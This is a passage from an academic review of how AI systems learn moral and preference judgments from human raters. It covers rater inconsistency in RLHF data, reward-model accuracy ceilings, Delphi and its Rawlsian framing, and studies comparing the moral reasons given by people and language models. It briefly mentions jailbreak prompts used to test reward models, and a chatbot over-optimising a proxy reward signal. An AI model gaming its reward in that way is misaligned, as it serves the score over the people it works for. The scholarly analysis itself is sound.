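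Brophy offers the comparison as a way to understand and improve training, and doesn't measure how raters work. He acknowledges that developers do the reflecting, since the chatbot has no beliefs to revise, and that they may aim for acceptable behaviour rather than justified moral views. He also acknowledges that feedback from a narrow group could teach a chatbot that group's parochial norms. Even if the comparison holds, a reward model is trained to reproduce considered judgments, which are only the starting point of reflection.

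### Choices without a stable preference

Two papers from 2026 question whether raters' choices pass the filter. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many recorded preferences do not reflect a stable preference of the rater. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people gave almost unrelated answers to some political questions when asked again later.

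Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such *non-attitudes*, which reflect no underlying preference, from *constructed preferences*, which people form when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference still carries some information. If Alice chooses the letter in 75% of the contexts in which someone might ask her, she has a weak preference for it, and a model can reasonably learn that.

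They tested for instability in two datasets in which people rated individual items on a 100-point scale. People scored chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. They used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. Some of these gaps may be reasonable, because similar prompts can differ in ways that matter.

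A stricter check used 44 PRISM cases in which a person had given different scores to exactly the same answer to the same prompt. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement problems such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled preference. The 57% is a share of these inconsistent repeats, not of all ratings. The classification relied partly on content. Inconsistent scores for a plain greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Their finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from how they defined the category.

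PluriHarms also examines three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. With only three pairs, this result depends heavily on whether raters would agree that the prompts are equivalent.

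People who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. We can't conclude that the new labels are better, because a person who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent on this measure, which could explain part of the difference in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

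They also acknowledge that many choices between two answers are probably stable, especially when one is clearly better. Their tests used ratings of single items, so the percentages may not apply to comparisons. The tests also can't detect when raters consistently interpret a question in different ways. If Alice always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and Bob always takes it to mean "comforting", both will be consistent while answering different questions.

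### Raters under strain

Raters' choices might also change when their working conditions change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could change what raters reward. They suggest that exhausted or distressed raters may favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the choices come from raters in this state, and that it raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$. The share who choose that answer then rises from $p_0$ to

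$$\bar p = p_0+f\delta.$$

With $f=0.20$ and $\delta=0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Raters would share this error, so collecting more choices under the same conditions wouldn't reduce it, even if they worked independently. If raters who work together also influence each other's state, the developer has less independent data than it seems. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

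A 53-to-47 split gives the comforting answer a lead of $\log(0.53/0.47)\approx 0.12$ in the reward model's scores. The last step of RLHF can magnify this lead. In the ideal case, this step multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over the other by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds become 3.3 times as high.

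These calculations show what would happen if the effect existed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation for illustration, and nobody has measured them for raters who compare chatbot answers. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material. These workers may also compare answers for the same contractors, but public records don't show how often.

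The hypothesis predicts that raters' liking for validating answers will grow as they see more distressing material, but checking this would require records that companies keep private. Outsiders could check whether chatbots are unusually validating when users describe distress but not when they ask neutral questions. This pattern would be weak evidence about raters, because a company could also have designed its chatbot to behave that way. A more direct test would have the same raters repeat some comparisons after a long break.

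### Changing the question and the training

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) presents experimental evidence that the way developers collect comparisons changes the answers. The experiments used a simple video game instead of chatbot answers. Participants learned how a delivery van gains and loses points on a grid, for example losing 1 for each move and gaining 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short routes.

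Participants could reasonably judge a route by the points the van had earned so far or by how far the route fell short of the best one available. A van that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination does well by the first rule and badly by the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group that they steered towards one of the rules. They steered participants by displaying the relevant numbers beside each route, training them to apply the rule, or changing only the question.

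The table shows how often participants' choices followed the rule in question.

| Method | Rule | People in steered / control group | Control | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Points so far | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers displayed | Closeness to best route | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points so far | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Closeness to best route | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
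| Training, then a new game | Points so far | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Closeness to best route | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Points so far | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Closeness to best route | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers had large effects, though a developer couldn't do this without already knowing what raters value. Training also had a large effect for the points rule, but those participants were then asked which path had the highest score so far, which they could answer correctly while preferring the other path. Trained participants often followed the points rule while only partly accepting it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated their agreement with it at 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the other rule.

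The change of question is the cleanest test because both groups had the same training. Control participants answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the steered group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second question raised agreement with the points rule by 10.4 percentage points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge paths that way. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither of two wording changes significantly shifted choices towards its intended rule, and one shifted them towards a different rule.

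Most of these experiments used small groups. The statistical tests compared hundreds of individual choices, but choices by the same person are related, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The experiments also taught all participants the same point system, which set what they were supposed to value. Raters comparing chatbot answers have no such system, and a new question might change what they care about as well as how they express it.

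Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful. A learning method has to assume a rule for how raters choose, and it works better when raters follow that rule. In eight of ten comparisons, learning from the steered group's choices more often produced a van that drove almost perfectly. The researchers could check this because they knew the true point system. A chatbot developer who changes the question can't check in the same way whether the new choices are closer to what raters would want on reflection.

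### Reading a reward model's accuracy

Developers usually report how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer that a rater chose. In the 2023 experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a reward model trained on judgments of helpfulness did this for 72.6% of held-out pairs. Newer models may well score higher. To interpret any such figure, we need to know how often two raters choose the same answer.

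If two randomly chosen raters agree on a share $A$ of pairs, averaged over the test, the noise ceiling lies between

$$A \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

For a given rate of agreement among raters, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is lowest when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and highest when they split in the same proportion on every pair. If raters agreed 60% of the time, the ceiling would be at most about 72%, and the 2023 model could hardly have done better. If they agreed 80% of the time, the ceiling would be between 80% and 89%, and the same model would have missed much of what the raters had in common. Developers seldom know how many raters would repeat their own choices, because widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two judgments of the same answer by the same person, as Ghafouri and colleagues note.

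The fitting method also doesn't maximize accuracy. In the tenant example, always choosing the majority's answer would match 73.3% of individual choices, averaged over the three pairs. The fitted scores match only 66.7%, because they rank the steps above the letter. A model can therefore fall short of the ceiling even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

Two reward models can also have the same accuracy but behave differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One model estimated a range of possible scores for each answer. When they ranked answers by the middle of that range, the harmful answer ranked higher on 32.1% of the jailbreaks.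 When they ranked by the low end, which penalizes answers that might be harmful, this fell to 13.4%. The model's accuracy on held-out judgments of helpfulness was 66.2% with either ranking.

Like any shared error, a shift caused by stress or wording usually affects the held-out choices as well as the training ones, so a model scores higher for learning it. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective" and warns that a chatbot can optimise it too far. Developers therefore also need new human judgments of the answers the chatbot gives after training, since it may have found high-scoring answers unlike any in the test set.

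High accuracy on comparisons supports the claim that the model can predict which answer this pool of raters tends to choose when asked that question under those conditions. This is close to predicting the majority label for each pair, though the tenant example shows that the two can differ. High accuracy doesn't show that the scores measure the average value raters place on an answer, because their choices don't contain that information. A standard reward model also can't represent individual verdicts, because it gives an answer the same score whether Alice or Bob is the rater. None of the experiments compared a reward model's scores with what raters would choose after learning more or thinking longer, so they provide no evidence that the model has learned the raters' reflective judgments.

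## Delphi and moral judgments learned from crowdworkers

A rater may prefer one chatbot answer to another because it is clearer or friendlier, so a reward model's scores mix moral judgment with other preferences. Delphi, a language model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, was trained directly on moral judgments. A user types in a situation and Delphi classifies it morally. For example, it classifies helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, based the design on an early paper by John Rawls. The public sent more than four million queries to their online demo.

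In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on unseen examples 92.8% of the time. What this shows depends on who the workers were, what they judged, and how many judged each item.

### Where the 1.7 million examples come from

Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Researchers had trained a version of it, UNICORN, to answer common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on their Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines four existing datasets.

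| Source | Examples | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Workers' rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Workers wrote stories containing moral and immoral actions |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Workers marked social media posts as offensive or not |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Yes-or-no labels on short, clear-cut scenarios |

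The judgments came from workers on Mechanical Turk. Where the original papers describe these workers, most were educated, white and American.

Several of the 1.7 million examples can come from one worker's judgment. Jiang and colleagues automatically reversed the rules of thumb, so Delphi learned to accept "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and reject "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". They also turned statements into questions, added background to actions, and varied spelling and punctuation.

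The labels cover more than morality. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticize Delphi and similar models in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They point out that Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. It also answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee for both Mormons and pregnant women, although the first is a religious matter and the second a medical one. Jiang and colleagues included such cases deliberately, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. Even so, a model could score high across all these items while scoring lower on the moral questions.

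### What the 92.8% measures

The 2025 article doesn't give the number of workers who labelled each source item. Talat and colleagues treat each example as a situation paired with one annotator's response. Their description fits Moral Stories, since a worker who sets out to describe an immoral action has chosen the label before writing the sentence.

If the test labels do come from single workers, the score implies a noise ceiling of about 93% or higher, which means that workers seldom disagreed about these items. That is plausible for clear-cut scenarios. The scoring could also hide some disagreement, because Jiang and colleagues merged "good" and "up to the individual" into one positive class when they calculated two-way accuracy.

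If each label was instead the most common answer of several workers, the 92.8% figure would directly measure agreement with the majority label. It would not reflect how much the workers disagreed, since a six-to-four vote produces the same label as a unanimous one.

There is a third possibility. The article's text describes 92.8% as a match with workers' labels, but it cites a chart whose caption describes an evaluation by people of 1,000 test examples. In the human evaluation that the article describes, three workers saw each of Delphi's answers and judged whether it was plausible, and the majority decided. A worker who thinks it is fine to ignore a friend's phone call might still accept "it's rude" as a plausible answer. Taking a majority also raises the score. If each worker accepts an answer with probability $q$, at least two of the three accept it with probability

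$$q^3+3q^2(1-q)=3q^2-2q^3.$$

This reaches 0.928 when $q$ is about 0.84, so individual workers could have rejected 16% of the answers without changing the reported figure.

On all three readings, the score measures how often Delphi matches the answer that most workers would give or accept. It can't show that Delphi predicts individual verdicts, because Delphi's input doesn't identify the judge and the test has no repeated judgments. It also can't show that Delphi has learned the pool average, because neither a single label nor a majority vote records how many workers gave each answer.

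Delphi probably owed much of its ability to earlier training. It scored 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples, or roughly 1,700, and 93.2% with all of them in the same experiment. This fits the argument that labels can direct a model to a task it already partly understands. Before it saw the labels, Delphi may have understood right and wrong, or only what people usually say about them.

Jiang and colleagues also compared Delphi with general-purpose models that are now several generations old. GPT-3, from 2020, scored 60.2% without examples in its prompt and 82.8% with them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that AI systems need explicit moral teaching, but part of the gap was probably due to the general-purpose models' unfamiliarity with how these datasets phrase and label things. Delphi had trained on data from the same sources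 as the test, and GPT-3 with a few examples scored higher than GPT-4 without any.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 259 situations they had built by adding context to simple actions. Delphi calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Whenever the added context changed people's judgments, Delphi's judgments changed in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the change matched too. Delphi could therefore often predict how a new fact would change people's minds. In the landlord example, this would help only if someone had first told Delphi about the written promise.

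### Rawls's competent judges

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951. As they describe it, Rawls imagined asking various people to judge many moral situations and looking for patterns in their answers. He never carried it out, but they suggest that crowdsourcing and neural networks now make it feasible. They contrast learning from "people at large" with learning rules from moral authorities.

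Rawls's own paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, is more selective. It defines competent moral judges, lists the conditions their judgments must meet to count as "considered", and uses only considered judgments in the procedure.

| Rawls's condition | Does Norm Bank meet it? |
|---|---|
| **The judge** | |
| has at least normal intelligence | Probably |
| has ordinary knowledge of the world and knows the particular facts of the case | Partly; a case is often only a phrase, such as "ignoring a phone call" |
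| is reasonable: follows evidence, weighs reasons on both sides, will reconsider, and allows for personal bias | No reported check |
| understands the conflicting interests, through experience or imagination | No reported check |
| **The judgment** | |
| has no foreseeable consequences for the judge | Probably |
| brings the judge no personal gain | Probably, since workers judged strangers |
| concerns a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one | Ordinary and easy, but often hypothetical |
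| follows careful inquiry into the facts and a fair hearing for everyone concerned | No |
| feels certain to the judge | No reported measure |
| is stable across competent judges and over time | No reported test |
| does not result from consciously applying ethical principles | Unclear, since many labels come from general rules |

Crowdworkers could qualify as competent judges. Rawls did not require more than normal intelligence, and he objected to defining competence by race or class. But nobody selected these workers for the qualities he listed, and a narrow pool can lack relevant knowledge. For instance, Delphi classifies eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as "normal", though people there consider it unclean and offensive.

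The crowdworkers' judgments most clearly fail Rawls's requirement of careful inquiry. He requires it because, without the relevant facts, "it is only by chance that a just decision can be made". The six raters in the landlord example were right by this kind of chance. Some of Norm Bank's situations come from real disputes, since Talat and colleagues trace much of the source text to Reddit, including a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. But the worker still has only one party's account, often reduced to a sentence.

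Rawls also treats disagreement differently. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know, he counts none of their judgments as considered. A majority vote would keep the item without recording the disagreement.

The condition about principles is meant to avoid circularity. Rawls wanted to test principles against judgments, and the test would prove little if the judges had used those principles to reach their judgments. He did allow common-sense rules such as "promises ought to be kept", so a worker's rule of thumb may be acceptable. However, a rule of thumb is a general statement, and Rawls was collecting decisions about particular cases.

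Delphi's output also differs from what Rawls wanted. His next step was an *explication*, a set of principles, expressible in ordinary language, that any competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same judgments. Delphi produces verdicts, but its 11 billion parameters aren't principles that a person could read and apply.

Even a dataset that met every condition would be open to objections to the procedure itself. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, argues that Rawls's results were more doctrinaire than such a method should have allowed. Norm Bank is linked to the 1951 paper at most in that both involve looking for patterns in many people's judgments.

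### Adding rules to the workers' judgments

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only on crowdworkers' judgments can learn prejudices that the workers share. They note that Rawls later adopted reflective equilibrium, in which judgments and principles can correct each other, and they concede that Delphi "does not complete both ends" of it. They describe Delphi as a foundation and try two ways of adding top-down guidance.

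To measure shared prejudice, Delphi's developers needed a standard that didn't come from the crowdworkers, so they used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and assumed that every group should have every right. Delphi gave the wrong response to 1.3% of the statements. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by social and economic status, such as homeless people. When the statements used "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the responses originally counted as wrong may therefore have been accurate, because poor people can't always exercise their rights in practice.

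Their first experiment, Delphi+, added training data on questions where Delphi often went wrong. The researchers chose 78,131 queries from the public demo, many about race, gender and other identities, and asked at least three workers to correct Delphi's answer to each. Errors on the human-rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% with the "should" wording. Crowdworkers still decided the answers, so the researchers guided the model only by choosing the questions. The workers also saw Delphi's answer first, which may have influenced theirs.

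The second experiment, Delphi-Hybrid, added explicit rules. It works in four steps:

1. The system rephrases a situation and splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child", for example, contains both "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the whole situation, the rephrasings and the parts.
3. Another model infers likely causes and effects. The system uses these to apply ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".
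4. The system looks for conflicts among all these verdicts, drops some of them, and takes a majority vote of the rest.

To decide which verdicts to drop, the program maximises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{(i,j)}x_{ij}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the program keeps verdict $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that verdict. The second sum runs over pairs of conflicting verdicts, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the program drops at least one of the pair. Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its rephrasings have weight 3, while its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from the rules have weight 1.

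Suppose Delphi calls a situation neutral and four verdicts from the rules call it wrong. Keeping all five verdicts scores $3+4=7$. Dropping Delphi's scores $4+4=8$, with 4 for the remaining verdicts and 4 for the resolved conflicts, so the program drops it. If only three verdicts from the rules opposed Delphi, both options would score 6.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the demo, and 2.0% less accurate on Norm Bank. Crowdworkers labeled both sets, and a majority of five decided the label for each demo query. The gain therefore shows that Delphi-Hybrid's rules corrected mistakes that Delphi made and most workers didn't. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which people have no trouble judging. If a rule corrected a mistake that most workers shared, it would lower the score, so we can't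 tell how much of the 2.0% drop reflects worse judgments.

Delphi-Hybrid also doesn't carry out reflective equilibrium. It can ignore a rule's verdict in one case, but it never revises the rule in response to a judgment, and it resolves conflicts between verdicts mostly by their weight and number. The researchers set the weights by what worked on their development data.

### Can a poll of raters stand in for ethics?

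Talat and colleagues object to the whole task of predicting moral verdicts, and say that such models are "unsafe at any accuracy". Their main argument has three steps:

1. Delphi learns from situations paired with people's responses, so at best it reproduces what a poll of its raters would have found at the time.
2. Ethical views form through debate, including dissent from what most people accept.
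3. An average of existing judgments therefore can't replace ethics.

The mathematics of training supports the first step. Under the standard loss for language models, which Talat and colleagues assume, the best-scoring model gives each judgment a probability equal to the share of raters who would make it. The same is true under squared error for yes-or-no labels. Delphi's users get less information than a full poll would give them, because they see one verdict without the share of raters behind it. But Delphi can estimate the result of a poll that nobody has run, since it answers questions about new situations.

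However, "at best" is too strong, because Delphi might avoid some of its raters' mistakes, as the students in the weak-to-strong experiments did. A developer couldn't confirm this from the raters' labels, so the first step is better understood as a limit on what Delphi's scores can show.

For the second step, Talat and colleagues cite the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of LGBTQ people, where dissenters changed what most people believed. They also cite prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. They contrast ethics with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, where the average guess was close to the true weight. An ox has one weight that anyone can check, and they consider it a category error to treat morality the same way.

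The examples are convincing evidence that majorities change their minds and sometimes should, but they don't show that ethics consists of debate. A moral realist could accept all of them and say that debate helps people discover moral facts, much as argument helps scientists. The claim that a prejudiced majority is wrong fits this view naturally. Someone who rejects moral facts can still condemn the prejudice by their own standards, as Talat and colleagues do, but would find it harder to explain why the majority is mistaken. On either view, the results of a poll taken before a debate can differ from what people conclude after it.

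The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the strong form of the second step. A shared error is enough to make the average judgment differ from the reflective one, whether people would find the error through debate, private thought or better information. The argument is also compatible with using polls as evidence within a debate, since people arguing about a law may reasonably want to know what others think of it.

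Talat and colleagues add that if developers derive a moral system from conflicting judgments, it will contradict itself. This can happen even when every rater is consistent. Suppose Alice thinks lying is always wrong and that leaving out a certain detail is lying, so she thinks the omission is wrong. Bob agrees that lying is always wrong but doesn't think the omission is a lie. Carol thinks it is a lie but thinks some lies are fine. Bob and Carol both accept the omission. By two votes to one, the group holds that lying is always wrong, that the omission is a lie, and that the omission is not wrong. A model that predicts the majority on every question would give all three answers.

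### Describing and prescribing

Jiang and colleagues reply that they are only describing what people think. In the preprint, they call Delphi a model of "human moral commonsense" and say they aren't trying to tell people or machines how to act. They note that some philosophers, including Rawls, believe a method like theirs could support prescriptive conclusions, but they say this would need further argument. In the 2025 article, they release Norm Bank without endorsing its judgments and say Delphi isn't ready to be an authoritative guide for everyday decisions. The demo also carried a warning not to use its answers as advice.

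Talat and colleagues answer that a moral judgment is a statement about how things ought to be, so a system that issues one is prescribing even if its developers don't intend it to. A system that only described the workers' views would output "Most of the workers we asked called this wrong" rather than "It's wrong." If Delphi only described people's views, they argue, its developers should compare it with surveys and other methods from social science. They also worry about accountability, because no worker holds all the views in Delphi's answers and nobody can ask the model to defend them.

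Talat and colleagues don't measure whether users take Delphi's answers as instructions. People can also read a short answer as shorthand for a longer one, as they do when a dictionary labels a word "offensive" without saying who finds it so. Developers could avoid much of the ambiguity by reporting who the raters were and the estimated share on each side. They would then need to train Delphi to predict that share and test how well it does, which its accuracy score doesn't measure.

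The critics have a stronger case about how Jiang and colleagues used the model. In one experiment, they had Delphi select the most morally positive sentences from a story generator, so its verdicts determined what another system wrote. The resulting stories scored 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the best alternatives on measures such as care and fairness. The human-rights test also applies a moral standard. If workers did believe that homeless people lack some right, a purely descriptive model should report that belief, but Jiang and colleagues counted it as bias and trained Delphi+ to reduce it. That was reasonable, but it meant correcting the workers' views, not just describing them.

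Delphi's scores support the claim that it predicts the answer most workers from a narrow, largely American pool would give or accept on everyday and often easy questions. They don't support claims about individual verdicts or the pool average. Only the human-rights test used a standard from outside the pool, and it covers one set of statements whose answers the researchers assumed in advance. The claim that Delphi learned the workers' reflective conclusions is untested, because nobody gave the workers missing facts or a chance to argue with each other and then checked whether Delphi had predicted their revised judgments.

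## Models that reach the raters' verdict on different grounds

Delphi's accuracy measures only how often its verdicts match the raters'. Suppose Delphi and a crowdworker both call an eviction wrong. The worker may be thinking of the landlord's broken promise, while Delphi's answer may depend on little more than the word "evicts". They would then disagree about a landlord who evicts a tenant without breaking a promise. A person's grounds also affect how new facts would change their judgment, so anyone who wants to know what people would conclude on reflection has reason to look at grounds as well as verdicts.

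Few researchers have done so. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. The vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts, and the evaluations put too much weight on verdicts and too little on reasoning.

### Performance and competence

In a 2026 *Nature* article, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, a model has *moral performance* if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence* if it produces them based on morally relevant considerations. Tests that score only outputs have what Haas and colleagues call a facsimile problem. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), the problem is that a model may imitate the surface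 of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

Haas and colleagues propose several ways to test for competence:

- Use cases that the model has never seen. Models have read most published moral test questions along with the commentary on them, so the new cases should also defeat a model that guesses what the tester wants to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.
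- Repeat each case with different wording and in different formats. They cite models that gave opposite answers to the same question when it called for a short open answer instead of a multiple choice.
- Swap details in and out, some relevant and some not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party. It is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday.

Some people use "competence" in a stronger sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack competence if the word implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others. All ten raters in the landlord example could be competent in the weaker sense and still not know about the promise.

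### Same verdicts, different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the reasons people and models give. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, one of the datasets behind Delphi, with 100 from each of its five domains: commonsense morality, deontology (duties and excuses), justice, utilitarianism and virtue. They left out items that a reader could settle from factual plausibility or single words. For each item, they collected judgments from three people, out of a pool of five with a broadly Central European background, and from seven language models. The models were three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four open models from Google's Gemma family or based on it.

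In three of the five domains, people and models chose their reasons from the same fixed lists. On commonsense items, if they judged an act wrong, they picked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises, telling the truth and showing respect. On deontology items, they decided whether an excuse for not doing something was reasonable, then chose a main reason from "impossible to fulfil", "irrelevant", "morally right" and "morally wrong". If they saw a moral issue, they could add principles from the list of ten. On justice items, they chose reasons such as "deserved" and "not deserved". In the other two domains, they wrote reasons in their own words, which the researchers didn't compare.

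The frontier models matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, and the open models on 78.5% to 85.9%. To interpret these figures, we can estimate how well another person would have done. Suppose a share $q$ of people like these raters would give one of the two possible answers to an item, and let $z=q(1-q)$. Two such people agree with probability $1-2z$. A fourth rater matches the majority of the first three with probability

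$$1-z-4z^2.$$

The raters agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. A fourth rater would therefore match the majority on 88.1% of items if the disagreement came from a few items on which raters split evenly, and on 92.6% if it were spread equally over all items. The frontier models matched the majority about as often as another rater would, or slightly less often.

Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges' sets of principles by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If Alice cites harm and promises while Bob cites harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. Where judges had to choose a single reason, the table shows how often they chose the same one.

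| Reasons compared | People with people | Frontier models with each other | Open models with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Deontology principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Deontology main reason (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Justice reason (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

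On commonsense items, people and frontier models both cited harm more than any other principle. It made up 41.3% of the principles people cited and 34.7% of those the models cited. The models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%), and promises and truthfulness less often.

People and models differed most on the deontology items. People's most common main reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9%), but both groups of models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% for frontier models and 55.8% for open ones). In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people marked it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't exempt anyone from a toll, while all the models marked it morally wrong. The principle people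 cited most often on these items was promise-keeping (26.9%), which models cited much less.

Claude and Gemini matched the majority almost equally often, but the mix of reasons Gemini gave was considerably further from the human mix than Claude's was. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference.

### How much do people share reasons?

These overlaps look less striking because the raters also agreed little with each other. Two raters' principles overlapped by only 0.420 on commonsense items and 0.265 on deontology. Replacing one rater with a model lowered these figures by 0.070 and 0.030. Machidon and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests for the overlaps, and in a pool of five, one person's habits could produce differences this small. They argue that low overlap among people isn't a failure of the study, because an act can be harmful,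 disrespectful and dishonest at once. That is a good reason not to treat any one principle as correct, but it also makes a small gap between people and models harder to interpret.

The single-choice reasons are better evidence of a real difference. Suppose 60% of people call an excuse irrelevant and 40% call it morally wrong. Two people agree with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, but a model that always says "irrelevant" agrees with 60% of them. In general, if $p_k$ is the share of people who give reason $k$,

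$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k.$$

A model that always chose people's most common reason would agree with people at least as often as they agree with each other. On deontology, people agreed with each other 63.2% of the time, but the models agreed with people only 53.7% of the time, so the models must often have chosen a less common reason. The frontier models agreed with each other 76.7% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random.

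Part of the difference may still have non-moral causes. The figures comparing people with models pool the models' results, and the less consistent open models may have lowered them. The comparison also appears to include items on which the person and the model gave different verdicts, and someone who accepts an excuse will naturally give a different reason from someone who rejects it. The models may also have read the categories differently from people. If a model took "morally wrong" to describe the whole exchange at the toll booth, its answer was sensible, because the driver had stolen a car. Giving both people and models worked examples of each category might show how much of the gap comes from such misunderstandings.

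Machidon and colleagues warn that a model's stated reason need not have caused its verdict, so they call such reasons "expressed moral grounds" and make no claim about what happens inside the model. A model might reach a verdict in one way and then produce a reason that fits it, as people sometimes do. We can partly check for this by changing the fact given as the reason. If a model says the eviction is wrong because the landlord broke a promise, we can remove the promise from the description and see whether the verdict changes.

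### Ready-made cases and buried facts

Before a model can respond to a promise, it has to notice that the promise matters. Most test items make this easy by leaving out irrelevant details and using words like "steal" or "lie". *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether models do as well without this help.

The researchers divided moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the relevant facts, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and saying what further information would help. In the first experiment, six models did all five tasks for 12 published vignettes, and 22 people recruited online did them for three vignettes each. They then picked the best human answer to each vignette. A separate group of 590 people compared pairs of answers and said which was better on each task.

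The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection. GPT-4o rewrote them to remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and a moral philosopher chose the final set. The researchers also collected answers from professional philosophers. This time 586 people compared the answers.

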